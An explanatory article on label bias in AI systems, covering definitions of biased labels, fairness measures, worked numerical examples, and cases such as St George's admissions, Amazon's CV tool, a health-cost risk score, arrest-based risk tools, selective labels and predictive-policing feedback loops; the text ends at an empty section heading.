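# Bias from data labelling and recorded human decisions in AI systems, and how it is detected and reduced

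## What is a label, and when is it biased?

Label bias is systematic error in the recorded answers, or labels, that an AI system learns from, where the rate or direction of the error differs between social groups. Some labels come from annotators, who judge examples one by one, usually for pay. Others are past decisions by officials, doctors and employers. A system trained on biased labels tends to repeat their errors on new people. Researchers have found label bias in health care, criminal justice, hiring and the moderation of online speech, as Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025) recount in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*.

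### Learning from recorded answers

The AI systems discussed here use supervised learning. A developer starts with examples, say 10,000 past job applications. Each example has features, which are the inputs the model may use (years of experience, school, the wording of the CV), and a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict (here "qualified" or "unqualified"). The developer sets some of the examples aside as a test set and fits the model to the rest, the training set. Fitting means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the training labels as closely as possible. The developer then runs the model on the test set and counts how often its predictions match the labels.

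Labels are the target during training and the standard the model's outputs are checked against afterwards. Practitioners often call them "ground truth", and *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for what models learn to replicate. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) spells out the assumption behind the term, which is that labels accurately measure the concepts a model is meant to learn. Nothing in the fitting procedure checks this assumption. If the errors in the labels follow a pattern that shows up in the features, the model will learn that pattern as readily as a real one.

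### The thing one wants to know, and what is on file

Social scientists use the word "construct" for the thing one wants to know, such as job ability, health need or the risk that someone will commit a crime. Nobody can observe these constructs directly, so a label stands in for them. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms arise from mismatches between the construct and the label.

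Their simplest example is height. If you measure someone many times with an accurate ruler, the small errors average out. On dating profiles, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles does not fix this, because the errors are mostly in the same direction and differ by sex.

Developers cannot measure most constructs directly, so they use a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the construct. A well-known example is using medical cost in place of medical need. Another is the use of arrests to measure reoffending in COMPAS, a risk assessment tool in the US justice system, whose documentation defines recidivism as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years." Whether someone is arrested depends partly on what the police do. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko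 and Goel, 2023) points out that people who behave in the same way may face different odds of arrest depending on where they live. A model can therefore become very good at predicting arrests while its predictions of crime get worse.

### Noise and bias

Label noise means labelling error from any cause. Chew and colleagues treat an annotator's answer as the true label plus an error, which they divide by source. Some of the error comes from the example, as when an ambiguous sentence confuses every annotator. Some comes from the annotator, as when a person without medical training gets medical claims wrong every time. The rest comes from circumstances such as tiredness.

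Machine learning researchers more often sort noise by what the chance of a mistake depends on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) gives the usual names for the three cases, though *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) warns that the field has not universally accepted this scheme. Labels are noisy completely at random if the chance of a mistake depends on nothing, as with a slip of the finger. They are noisy at random if it depends on the true answer, as when doctors miss an illness more often than they diagnose one that is absent. They are noisy not at random if it also depends on the features of the example, which includes error that depends on a person's group if group membership counts as a feature. Many tools for finding wrong labels assume that error depends on the true answer alone, which rules out label bias from the start.

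Two numbers for each group make the idea exact:

f = P(recorded negative, given truly positive and in the group)

e = P(recorded positive, given truly negative and in the group)

The rate f is the share of qualified people whom the record lists as unqualified, and e is the share of unqualified people whom it lists as qualified. Li and colleagues (2025) say that label bias exists when f, e, or both differ between groups. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) use the same two rates in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*. Ceccon and colleagues use only f because they study errors that take a favourable label away from a disadvantaged group.

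An earlier definition is simpler but worse. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) called labels biased if the share of correct labels differs between groups. Suppose each of two groups has 50 qualified and 50 unqualified members. Clerks wrongly pass 10 unqualified people in the first group and wrongly fail 10 qualified people in the second. The labels are 90% correct in both groups, so this test finds no bias, even though the errors help the first group and hurt the second. The test can also raise a false alarm. If clerks wrongly fail a fifth of the qualified people in every group, but half of one group is qualified and only a tenth of the other, then 10% of labels are wrong in the first group and 2% in the second. The flip rates f and e handle both cases correctly.

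Researchers use the term "label bias" in different ways. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues apply it to any outcome recorded with measurement error, whether or not the error depends on group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) extends it to systematic errors tied to a particular annotator, tool or protocol. In the narrower sense, which is the one relevant to discrimination, label bias is error that differs between social groups.

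All these definitions compare the label with a truth that somebody has to specify. Li and colleagues concluded in 2022 that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, without stating the construct the label is meant to measure. Their example is Adult, a widely used dataset from the 1994 US census whose label records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men and about a tenth of the women do. The label may be perfectly accurate as a record of income, but it becomes biased if a developer treats it as a measure of skill, because it also reflects women's lower pay and unpaid work at home.

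### Where the error comes from

The 2022 paper also traces label bias to three sources, a classification that its authors kept in their later work.

One source of label bias is human judgement, because annotators and experts bring their prejudices and gaps in knowledge to it. For example, people who score as more sexist on a standard questionnaire are less likely to notice and report gender bias in image search results. Annotators of online posts more often labelled hate speech as harmless when it targeted the LGBTQ community.

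A label can also be biased because the measurement behind it is less accurate for one group, even if it measures the right quantity. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in the blood, missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A model trained to predict their readings, perhaps to adjust a ventilator, would learn from labels with the same bias.

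A label can also differ from the construct, which is the quality it is meant to measure. A college that wants students who will succeed may train a model on grades or class rank. The grades can be free of error and still leave out much of what success means, and that omission may favour some groups over others.

These sources of bias often occur together. A promotion label, for example, suffers from a construct gap because promotion is a poor proxy for ability, and from biased judgement because managers decided who got promoted. Distinguishing the sources is still useful because their remedies differ. Better annotators or a better sensor would not fix a model that predicts the wrong quantity.

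Errors in the features are a separate problem from label bias. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of a lender that uses "days worked in the past three years" to judge job stability. That input understates the stability of women who took maternity leave, even if every label is correct.

### Measures of fairness

Analysts check whether a model treats groups differently by comparing its true positive and false positive rates across groups. If "qualified" is the positive answer, the true positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it approves.

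Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group. Calculating it requires the model's decisions and people's group membership, but no labels. Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rates are equal, so qualified people have the same chance of approval in either group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with equalized odds, a stricter version that also requires equal false positive rates.

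"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" makes two objections to demographic parity. A firm can satisfy it by approving qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor when the groups differ in the share of members who qualify, whereas equal opportunity always allows one. In the paper's test on 301,536 credit scores, a lender would have kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity.

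This argument is sound as long as the labels are good. "Perfect" here means in perfect agreement with the recorded outcome, and Hardt and colleagues themselves cautioned that the measurement of that outcome might be unreliable or biased. If it is, the error carries over into equal opportunity but not into demographic parity.

### A worked example

For example, groups A and B each have 100 people, of whom 50 are truly qualified. An employer's staff recorded everyone correctly except 10 qualified people in group B, whom they entered as unqualified. So f is 0 for group A and 10/50, or 0.2, for group B, while e is 0 for both. A model then reproduces the record exactly.

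| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified according to the record | 50 | 40 |
| Approved by the model | 50 | 40 |
| True positive rate, scored against the record | 50/50 = 100% | 40/40 = 100% |
| True positive rate, scored against the truth | 50/50 = 100% | 40/50 = 80% |

The model makes no errors when scored against the record, and it satisfies equal opportunity. When scored against the truth, it rejects one in five qualified people from group B and no qualified people from group A. The record lists the ten people as unqualified, so the first calculation leaves them out of the qualified group and counts their rejections as correct. A test set with the same errors therefore cannot expose the problem.

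Demographic parity shows a gap because the model approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. But the approval rates would be the same if only 40 people in group B were qualified. The measure therefore can't show whether the gap comes from a difference in qualifications or from errors in the recorded labels.

Wang and colleagues give a general formula. A group's qualified members consist of a share 1 − f with correct labels and a share f with wrong ones. Suppose the model approves the former at the true positive rate calculated from the record, and the latter at the false positive rate calculated from the record. Then:

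actual true positive rate = (1 − f) × recorded true positive rate + f × recorded false positive rate

For group B this gives 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% = 80%, as in the table. If the model satisfies equalized odds on the record, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the hidden gap, which is the difference between the recorded true and false positive rates multiplied by the difference in f. For the perfect copy, the gap is 1 × 0.2, or 20 percentage points. For a cruder model with recorded rates of 80% and 20%, it is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 points. On this account, the hidden unfairness grows as the model fits the biased record more closely.

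The formula is exact for a model that copies the labels perfectly, but less reliable for other models. Wang and colleagues assume that the mistakes fall at random among a group's qualified members. If so, the people whom staff wrongly failed have similar CVs to the other qualified people, and a model that works from CVs should approve both at about the same rate. It might even correct the mistakes. If CVs separated the qualified from the unqualified cleanly, 80% of the strong CVs in group B would still be labelled "qualified", and a model that followed the majority label would approve all 50. The full 20-point loss would carry over to new applicants only if the mistakes followed a pattern that the model could find, for instance if staff failed everyone from a particular school.

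Random labelling mistakes cause harm when the features don't fully determine the correct label. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have the same CV, and 60% of people with such CVs in both groups are truly qualified. The recorded rate is 60% in group A but 48% in group B, because staff missed a fifth of the qualified people in group B. A model that approves anyone whose recorded chance is above 50% will accept the first applicant and reject the second if it can tell the groups apart. If it can't, and the groups are equally common among such CVs, it uses the average rate of 54% and accepts both.

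A model can often infer a person's sex or race from other inputs, even after the columns for them are deleted. Sex and race are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which the law restricts discrimination. An input that reveals one, such as a first name or a postcode, is called a proxy feature. It stands in for the group, whereas a proxy label stands in for the construct. Ceccon and colleagues measured how much the remaining columns of the Adult dataset reveal about sex by training a second model to guess it. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, that model correctly told which was which about 93% of the time.

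*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a general relation for models that take applications as text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent documents. The more the embeddings encode group membership, the more likely the model is to inherit any bias in the labels. The derivation also includes a term for the bias a model would show even if it had learned from correct labels, and this term can be nonzero.

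## How do records of past decisions become biased labels?

Hospitals, employers and police forces keep records for their own purposes, such as billing patients or processing applications. Developers often take labels from these records because they already exist and cover thousands of people. But an entry about a person often reflects how the institution treated that person, as well as facts about them.

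### St George's medical school

In the 1970s, assessors at St George's Hospital Medical School in London rejected about three quarters of applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wrote a computer program to take over this first round, as IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts. He wanted to save time and hoped to make the screening more consistent. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

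Franglen modelled the program on the assessors' past choices, which the school took as a measure of an applicant's suitability. The assessors had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three points on average.

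Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) estimated in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that up to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), the official record of the UK Parliament, the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. It also offered places to three people it had turned down.

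At St George's, Franglen tuned the admissions program by hand and no algorithm fitted the weights, though people often describe it as an early case of a machine learning from biased data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, calls the old admission files "training data". The commission's own report, quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), found that Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to match. He put in the negative weightings for women and "non-Caucasian" applicants himself. When colleagues questioned such rules, he replied that they came from data on earlier admissions, which may well be true.

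This made little difference to the applicants. Franglen adjusted numbers until the output matched the record, which is what fitting does automatically. The school then judged the program by how often it agreed with the same assessors. If the assessors would also have rejected those 60 applicants, a program without the penalties would have agreed with them less often and looked worse.

Hand-tuning made the discrimination easier to prove, because investigators could find the penalties in the program, whereas an assessor's private prejudice leaves no such record. *A Blot on the Profession* reports that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. As the editorial acknowledges, these percentages mean little without data on who applied, but they suggest that St George's may not have been the worst offender.

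### Amazon's CV-screening tool

Amazon began building programs to rate job applicants in 2014. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the work, describes 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. The tool gave candidates one to five stars. Its developers taught the models to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs, which covered ten years and came mostly from men.

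By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured CVs with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

Nobody has published a count of the women affected, and there may have been few. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they looked at its output. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

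It is also unclear what the label was, because Dastin doesn't report which outcome the models learned to predict. If it was whether Amazon had hired the applicant, a shortage of women among the applicants would not be enough to explain the penalty. Suppose 10,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the company hires 5% of each. The word "women's" then doesn't help a model predict who gets hired. A real penalty would mean that Amazon had hired a smaller share of the applicants with that word on their CVs, either because recruiters were biased or because those applicants differed in some other way.

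Suppose instead that the models looked for CVs resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers. The word "women's" would be rare on those CVs because most of the engineers were men, so the models would penalise it even if every past hiring decision had been fair. Goodman explains the case roughly this way in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union. The Amazon tool is therefore good evidence that a model can pick up sex differences from CVs, but weaker evidence of biased labels than its fame suggests.

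### Medical cost as a measure of need

The evidence is much better for an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients at or above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those between the 55th and 96th were flagged for a possible place, depending on their doctor's input. The recorded quantity was the cost of a patient's health care, and users of the score treated it as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

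Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues tested the score in a 2019 *Science* study, which Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* summarises. Among patients with the same score, Black and white patients had about the same later medical costs, so the algorithm predicted costs well, which was its stated purpose. But the Black patients were much sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients.

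The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers attributed this to Black patients using less health care, and suggested communication, trust or bias as possible reasons. Suppose a typical white patient costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness and a typical Black patient costs $1,600. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four illnesses in the white patient and five in the Black patient. If costs rose in proportion to the number of illnesses, a 26% gap in illness would mean that spending per illness was about 21% lower for Black patients.

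Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias. A 26% gap in illness can have such a large effect because only patients with the top 3% of scores qualify automatically, and a modest shift in one group's scores changes its share a lot near the extreme of a distribution.

This algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its predictions with recorded costs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The researchers found it only because they had a second measure, the count of chronic illnesses, to compare with the label. If Black patients see doctors less often, that count will miss some of their undiagnosed illnesses, and the true gap could be larger than 26%.

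*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises that the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre. However, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version with a different target, which reduced the bias. Cost was an understandable choice of target, since sicker patients tend to cost more and other companies' algorithms for the same purpose also predicted it.

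### Arrests as a measure of crime

Developers of risk assessment tools such as COMPAS take an arrest to mean that the person offended, and no arrest to mean that they did not.

Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit an offence over two years. If police patrol the first heavily and the second lightly, they might arrest 40 offenders in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on these arrests will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky (4% against 2%), although both groups offend at the same rate.

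If "offended" is the positive answer, f is the share of offenders whom the record lists as law-abiding. It is 60% in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood and 80% in the other, so the model treats people worse in the neighbourhood with the more accurate labels. Unlike in the hiring example, where qualified people wrongly lost a favourable label, the errors here give people a favourable label they should not have, and more of these errors occur in the lightly patrolled neighbourhood. An analyst who looked only for the group with the most labelling errors would misjudge who was being harmed. Wrongful arrests, which raise e, would add to the harm if they were also concentrated in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood.

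Real records are biased for several reasons. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning by Kristian Lum and William Isaac that if police focus on certain ethnic groups and neighbourhoods, their records will over-represent those groups and neighbourhoods. Using such records to direct patrols can make the imbalance grow. Police also learn of many crimes from the public, and Li and colleagues cite a study in which differences in how often people report crime led to bias in predictive policing. They cite another in which even small biases in the labels made a tool for predicting reoffending perform differently across races.

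It is hard to say how much harm arrest labels do. The health researchers could count illnesses, but nobody has a list of everyone who committed a crime.

### When an instrument makes the error

Records can contain errors that differ by group even when nobody has made a biased judgement, as with the pulse oximeters mentioned earlier. The device clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from how much light passes through. Hospitals store the reading as the patient's oxygen level. The reading tends to be too high in patients with darker skin, so the device misses low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The risk is that patients who need oxygen don't get it because their reading looks normal.

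Li and colleagues attribute such errors to measurement tools designed around the needs of one group. This bias is easier to measure than the bias in arrests, because a laboratory can test a blood sample taken at the same time. The blood test result is a gold label, a label from a more trusted source that analysts use to check the others.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Deleting race and sex from the data does not prevent bias when proxy features remain. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this kind of deletion "fairness through unawareness". St George's shows how little it can achieve, because the school's application form had no question about race.

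A small calculation shows how the bias gets through. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and equally qualified, but past selectors passed 50% of A and 40% of B. A developer deletes the group column and keeps the postcode. Nine in ten members of B live in one district, along with one in ten members of A. If the selectors paid no attention to postcodes, the recorded pass rates are:

in the district: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% = 41%

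elsewhere: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 50% = 49%

A model that has only the postcode will learn these two rates. Its average score for members of B is 0.9 × 41% + 0.1 × 49% = 41.8%, and for members of A it is 48.2%. The deletion therefore reduces the gap only from 10 points to 6.4. The model also gives a low score to the members of A who live in the district, whom the selectors had treated well.

Deleting the postcode too would usually leave other proxy features in place. Amazon edited its programs to ignore the terms that had caused trouble, but Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. A combination of harmless-looking inputs can also act as a proxy. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90% of the people who drive a certain car, live in a certain area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark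 skin. Deleting every input that contributes to such a combination would leave a model with very little information.

Equal approval rates don't prove that the proxies are gone. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the two effects cancel out in the totals. The thesis includes a test for this, which trains a second model to predict people's group from how much each input raised or lowered their scores. Predictions that beat chance are a sign of unequal treatment. This standard is demanding, because a model that rewards degrees would probably fail it wherever one group has more of them, even if the degrees are relevant to the job.

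Deleting race from the data can even do harm. According to *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), giving the algorithm access to race is sometimes the best way to reduce the effects of biased data. Suppose a model predicts illness using past medical cost as one of its inputs, and a cost of $5,000 indicates more illness in a Black patient than in a white one. With access to race, the model can learn this and raise its estimate for the Black patient, but without it, the model has to treat the two patients alike. Access to race helps here because the error is in an input and the label is sound. If cost is the label, a model with access to race learns that Black patients cost less and lowers their scores. So whether to delete race depends on where the error is, which a developer can't tell from the list of columns.

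### Is an accurate record of an unjust world biased?

In all these cases the label differs from a fact that could in principle be checked, such as how ill a patient is. Researchers disagree about what to call a label that is accurate but reflects an injustice. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people may live further from work and be delayed more by traffic jams and unreliable public transport. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, they will be late more often, and the time sheets will record this correctly.

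Li and colleagues count only errors as label bias. Under this definition, the time sheets, like the income labels in the Adult dataset, are unbiased as a record. They become biased only when the employer uses them to measure something other than lateness, such as job performance. This definition is useful because it identifies a specific mistake and a remedy. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* treats regulating discrimination as a problem of working out which choice produced a disparity. It argues that this is easier with an algorithm, because anyone with access to it can see which outcome the developers told it to predict. Calling every unequal dataset biased would make it harder to distinguish between a bad measurement, a badly chosen target and an unequal society.

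The opposing view is that an outcome can itself be unjust, however accurately it is measured. The blog Healthcare Economist (2023) discusses a paper by Basu that makes a version of this argument. Economists who study equality of opportunity separate a person's circumstances, such as race or parental income, from the person's effort. They consider a difference in outcomes unfair if it remains between people who make the same effort. Basu replies that effort isn't entirely a choice. Past barriers to effort can accumulate, so that someone who makes the same effort as others today still ends up in worse health. A model that predicts health outcomes is then partly predicting the effects of those barriers.

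Some of this disagreement is only about words. Ferrara gives the example of a lender that turns down creditworthy minority applicants because its data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing loans in minority neighbourhoods. Both sides can call this bias, since the applicants would have repaid and the prediction is wrong. The two definitions give different answers when a group really does repay less often because discrimination has kept its wages low. The label is then correct and measures what the lender wants to know, so there is no label bias on the narrow definition. The data are still biased on the wider one, and a lender who acts on them will make it harder for the group to recover.

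The narrow definition is more useful for finding errors because it gives an auditor something to check. The wider one requires a description of how people would have fared in a just world, which nobody has observed. Changing an accurate label to fit that description can also harm the people it was meant to help. If past barriers have made a group sicker, a hospital that replaced that group's real illnesses with the ones they would have had in a just world would give them less care.

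An accurate label is not necessarily fair to use. The same kind of record can help a disadvantaged group when a hospital uses it to find people who need treatment, and hurt the group when a lender uses it to turn people away. Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, is wary of attempts to turn fairness into a mathematical property of algorithms, ahead of regulation or in place of it. That worry applies to labels too, since a lender could show that its labels contain no errors and still be accountable for how it uses them.

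## What happens when outcomes are recorded only for some people?

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases the defendant. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because they exist only for people who received a certain earlier decision. The people with labels differ from the rest, even if every recorded label is correct, because whoever made the earlier decision was trying to predict the same outcome as the model.

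More than one person's decision may determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how a US judge decides whether to set bail and how much, and the defendant then pays or doesn't. The outcome data leaves out anyone who stays in jail, so it probably under-represents defendants without money.

### A loan officer who knows more than the file

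Suppose 200 people with identical files apply for a loan. An officer interviews them and gets a good impression of 100, of whom 90 would repay, and a bad impression of the other 100, of whom 50 would repay. The officer approves the first 100 and keeps no record of the interviews.

A model fitted to the approved loans will estimate that people with this file repay 90% of the time. It will give the same estimate for the people the officer rejected, whose true rate is 50%. A lender that replaced the officer with the model and approved everyone would expect 20 defaults and get 60. Testing the model on other loans the officer approved would not reveal the mistake, because about 90% of those borrowers repay too.

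If the officer had picked 100 of the 200 by lottery, the record would have shown roughly the true rate of 70%. Labels are missing at random if the decision depended only on recorded features, and missing not at random if it also depended on an unrecorded factor related to the outcome. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second case, in which staff reject applicants for a County Court Judgment, a British court order over a debt, that is not in the model's data. Lenders can rarely tell which case applies, because the hidden factors are not in the data. Even when labels are missing at random, the record may contain nobody who resembles the lowest-scoring applicants.

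D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed whether the AI system was right to reject applicants whom loan officers had approved. But there was no such data on applicants the system would have approved and the officers had rejected, because they received no loans. A lender hoping to extend credit to more people most needs data on this second group.

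Selective labels can make a group that officers treat harshly look better or worse than it is. If two groups are equally creditworthy but officers demand a better impression from group B, the approved members of B will repay more often, and B will look safer. If someone then fills in the missing outcomes by recording every rejected applicant as a defaulter, B will look riskier instead. Suppose 80 of 100 people in each group would repay, and officers reject a fifth of group A and two fifths of group B without regard to who would repay. Recording the rejected applicants as defaulters mislabels 16 of the 80 good borrowers in A and 32 of the 80 in B. This turns the missing labels into label bias, with a flip rate f of 20% for A and 40% for B.

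*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) attributes a more careful version to De-Arteaga and colleagues. This version fills in a negative outcome only where several decision-makers consistently reject a case. That is reasonable if they agree because they have spotted a real risk, but if they share a prejudice, the filled-in labels will reflect it.

### Lenient and strict judges

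Some judges release more defendants than others, and some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used such differences in leniency to compare algorithms with people, a method they called contraction. They applied it to data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 70. An algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and an analyst removes the 20 ranked riskiest. That leaves 70 people, as many as the strict judge released, and court records show whether each of them returned. If 10 of them failed to return, against 14 of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The calculation needs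 no missing outcomes because the analyst never adds anyone the lenient judge detained.

Strictly speaking, this tests a lenient judge and an algorithm working in sequence. The algorithm on its own might have released some of the ten people the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions and also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one policy simulation, releasing people according to an algorithm's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. These effects are large, but the figures are upper estimates and no court acted on the predictions.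 Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, so a decision that looks like a mistake may serve another aim.

Such comparisons need two assumptions, described in *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual on the method. Cases must be assigned to judges at random, and the judge must affect the outcome only through the decision under study. The first assumption fails if strict judges sit on days with more serious cases, and the second fails if lenient judges also attach easier conditions to release. The manual adds that judges differ mainly on close calls. Comparing them therefore reveals little about defendants whom every judge would jail.

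D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for randomised trials in which some judges get AI advice and others don't. The method measures exactly how much the advice changes the quality of decisions, provided that an outcome depends only on the decision and not on how the judge reached it. For an AI system deciding alone, it gives only a range for the quality of its decisions. If judges jail 10% of all defendants despite the system's recommendation to release them, anywhere from none to all of that 10% might have failed if released. Pooling the two arms of the trial narrows the range more than comparing with the most lenient decision-maker, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did.

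### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders more often try to estimate the missing outcomes, a practice known as reject inference. In the simplest version, an analyst fits a model to approved loans, uses it to score the rejected applicants, and labels each applicant good or bad according to a cut-off. In the earlier example, this method would label all 100 rejected people as good, and half of those labels would be wrong.

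Another method, parcelling, groups rejected applicants by score and assumes that each group would default more often than approved borrowers with similar scores. This can work even when officers used hidden information, but the analyst has to choose how much higher to set the default rate. In the example, the correct difference is 40 percentage points, which the analyst could not work out from the lender's records.

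According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers attribute any benefit from reject inference to chance, while others expect moderate gains. Most studies can't settle this because they test the methods on people whom lenders had approved. Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of small loans that a lender had approved at random, so it represented everyone who applied. They concluded that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve a scoring model. Correcting the evaluation of the model helped more. Their method for estimating performance combines the known outcomes with prior knowledge about rejected applicants, and using it to choose the approval rate raised profit by about 8%.

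### How patrols produce their own evidence

When an institution keeps retraining a model on the results of its own decisions, the gaps in the record can grow. The best-studied example is predictive policing, in which software uses past incidents to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac of police in Oakland, California, using a product called PredPol to find drug crime. Lum and Isaac estimated the true pattern of drug use from public health data. PredPol's predictions moved far from that pattern and repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) notes that these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black.

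To explain why, Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B:

1. Each area starts with a count of recorded incidents.
2. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random with odds in proportion to the counts.
3. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate. The other area adds nothing to the record.
4. A discovery raises the area's count, and so the chance of a visit the next day.

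Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in area A and 11% in area B. A fair division would give B about 52% of the visits, but Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share approaches 100% in the long run. Each area's count of recorded incidents grows in proportion to its own size times the crime rate, so B's count grows by a larger percentage than A's. If the two rates are equal, the final division depends only on the starting counts and chance. If each area starts with one recorded incident, every division is equally likely.

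However, the long-run result can take a very long time to appear. If both areas start with 100 incidents, a rough calculation from the same model suggests that A's count would reach the millions before B got three quarters of the visits. The simulation of two busy Oakland neighbourhoods, which had a wider gap in crime and gradually gave old incidents less weight, moved much faster. The busier neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share converged on 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

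Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, only a few percentage points too many. This result assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at the true rate, but the paper cites considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. In the simulations of PredPol itself, runaway feedback remained a problem even with many reports.

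As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose crime is equally common in two areas, but police go to A on 90 days out of 100 and find nine crimes, and go to B on the other 10 days and find one. Discarding 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B leaves an average of 0.9 in each. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input this way, its predictions fluctuated widely around the correct ratio.

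All of this evidence comes from simulations in which officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go and patrols don't deter anyone. The loop appears even under these favourable assumptions, so it doesn't require biased officers. The filter, however, relies on officers finding crime at its true rate. If they stop people more readily in one area, the count of crimes discovered there will be inflated, and the filter won't correct for this.

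### Retraining a credit model on its own decisions

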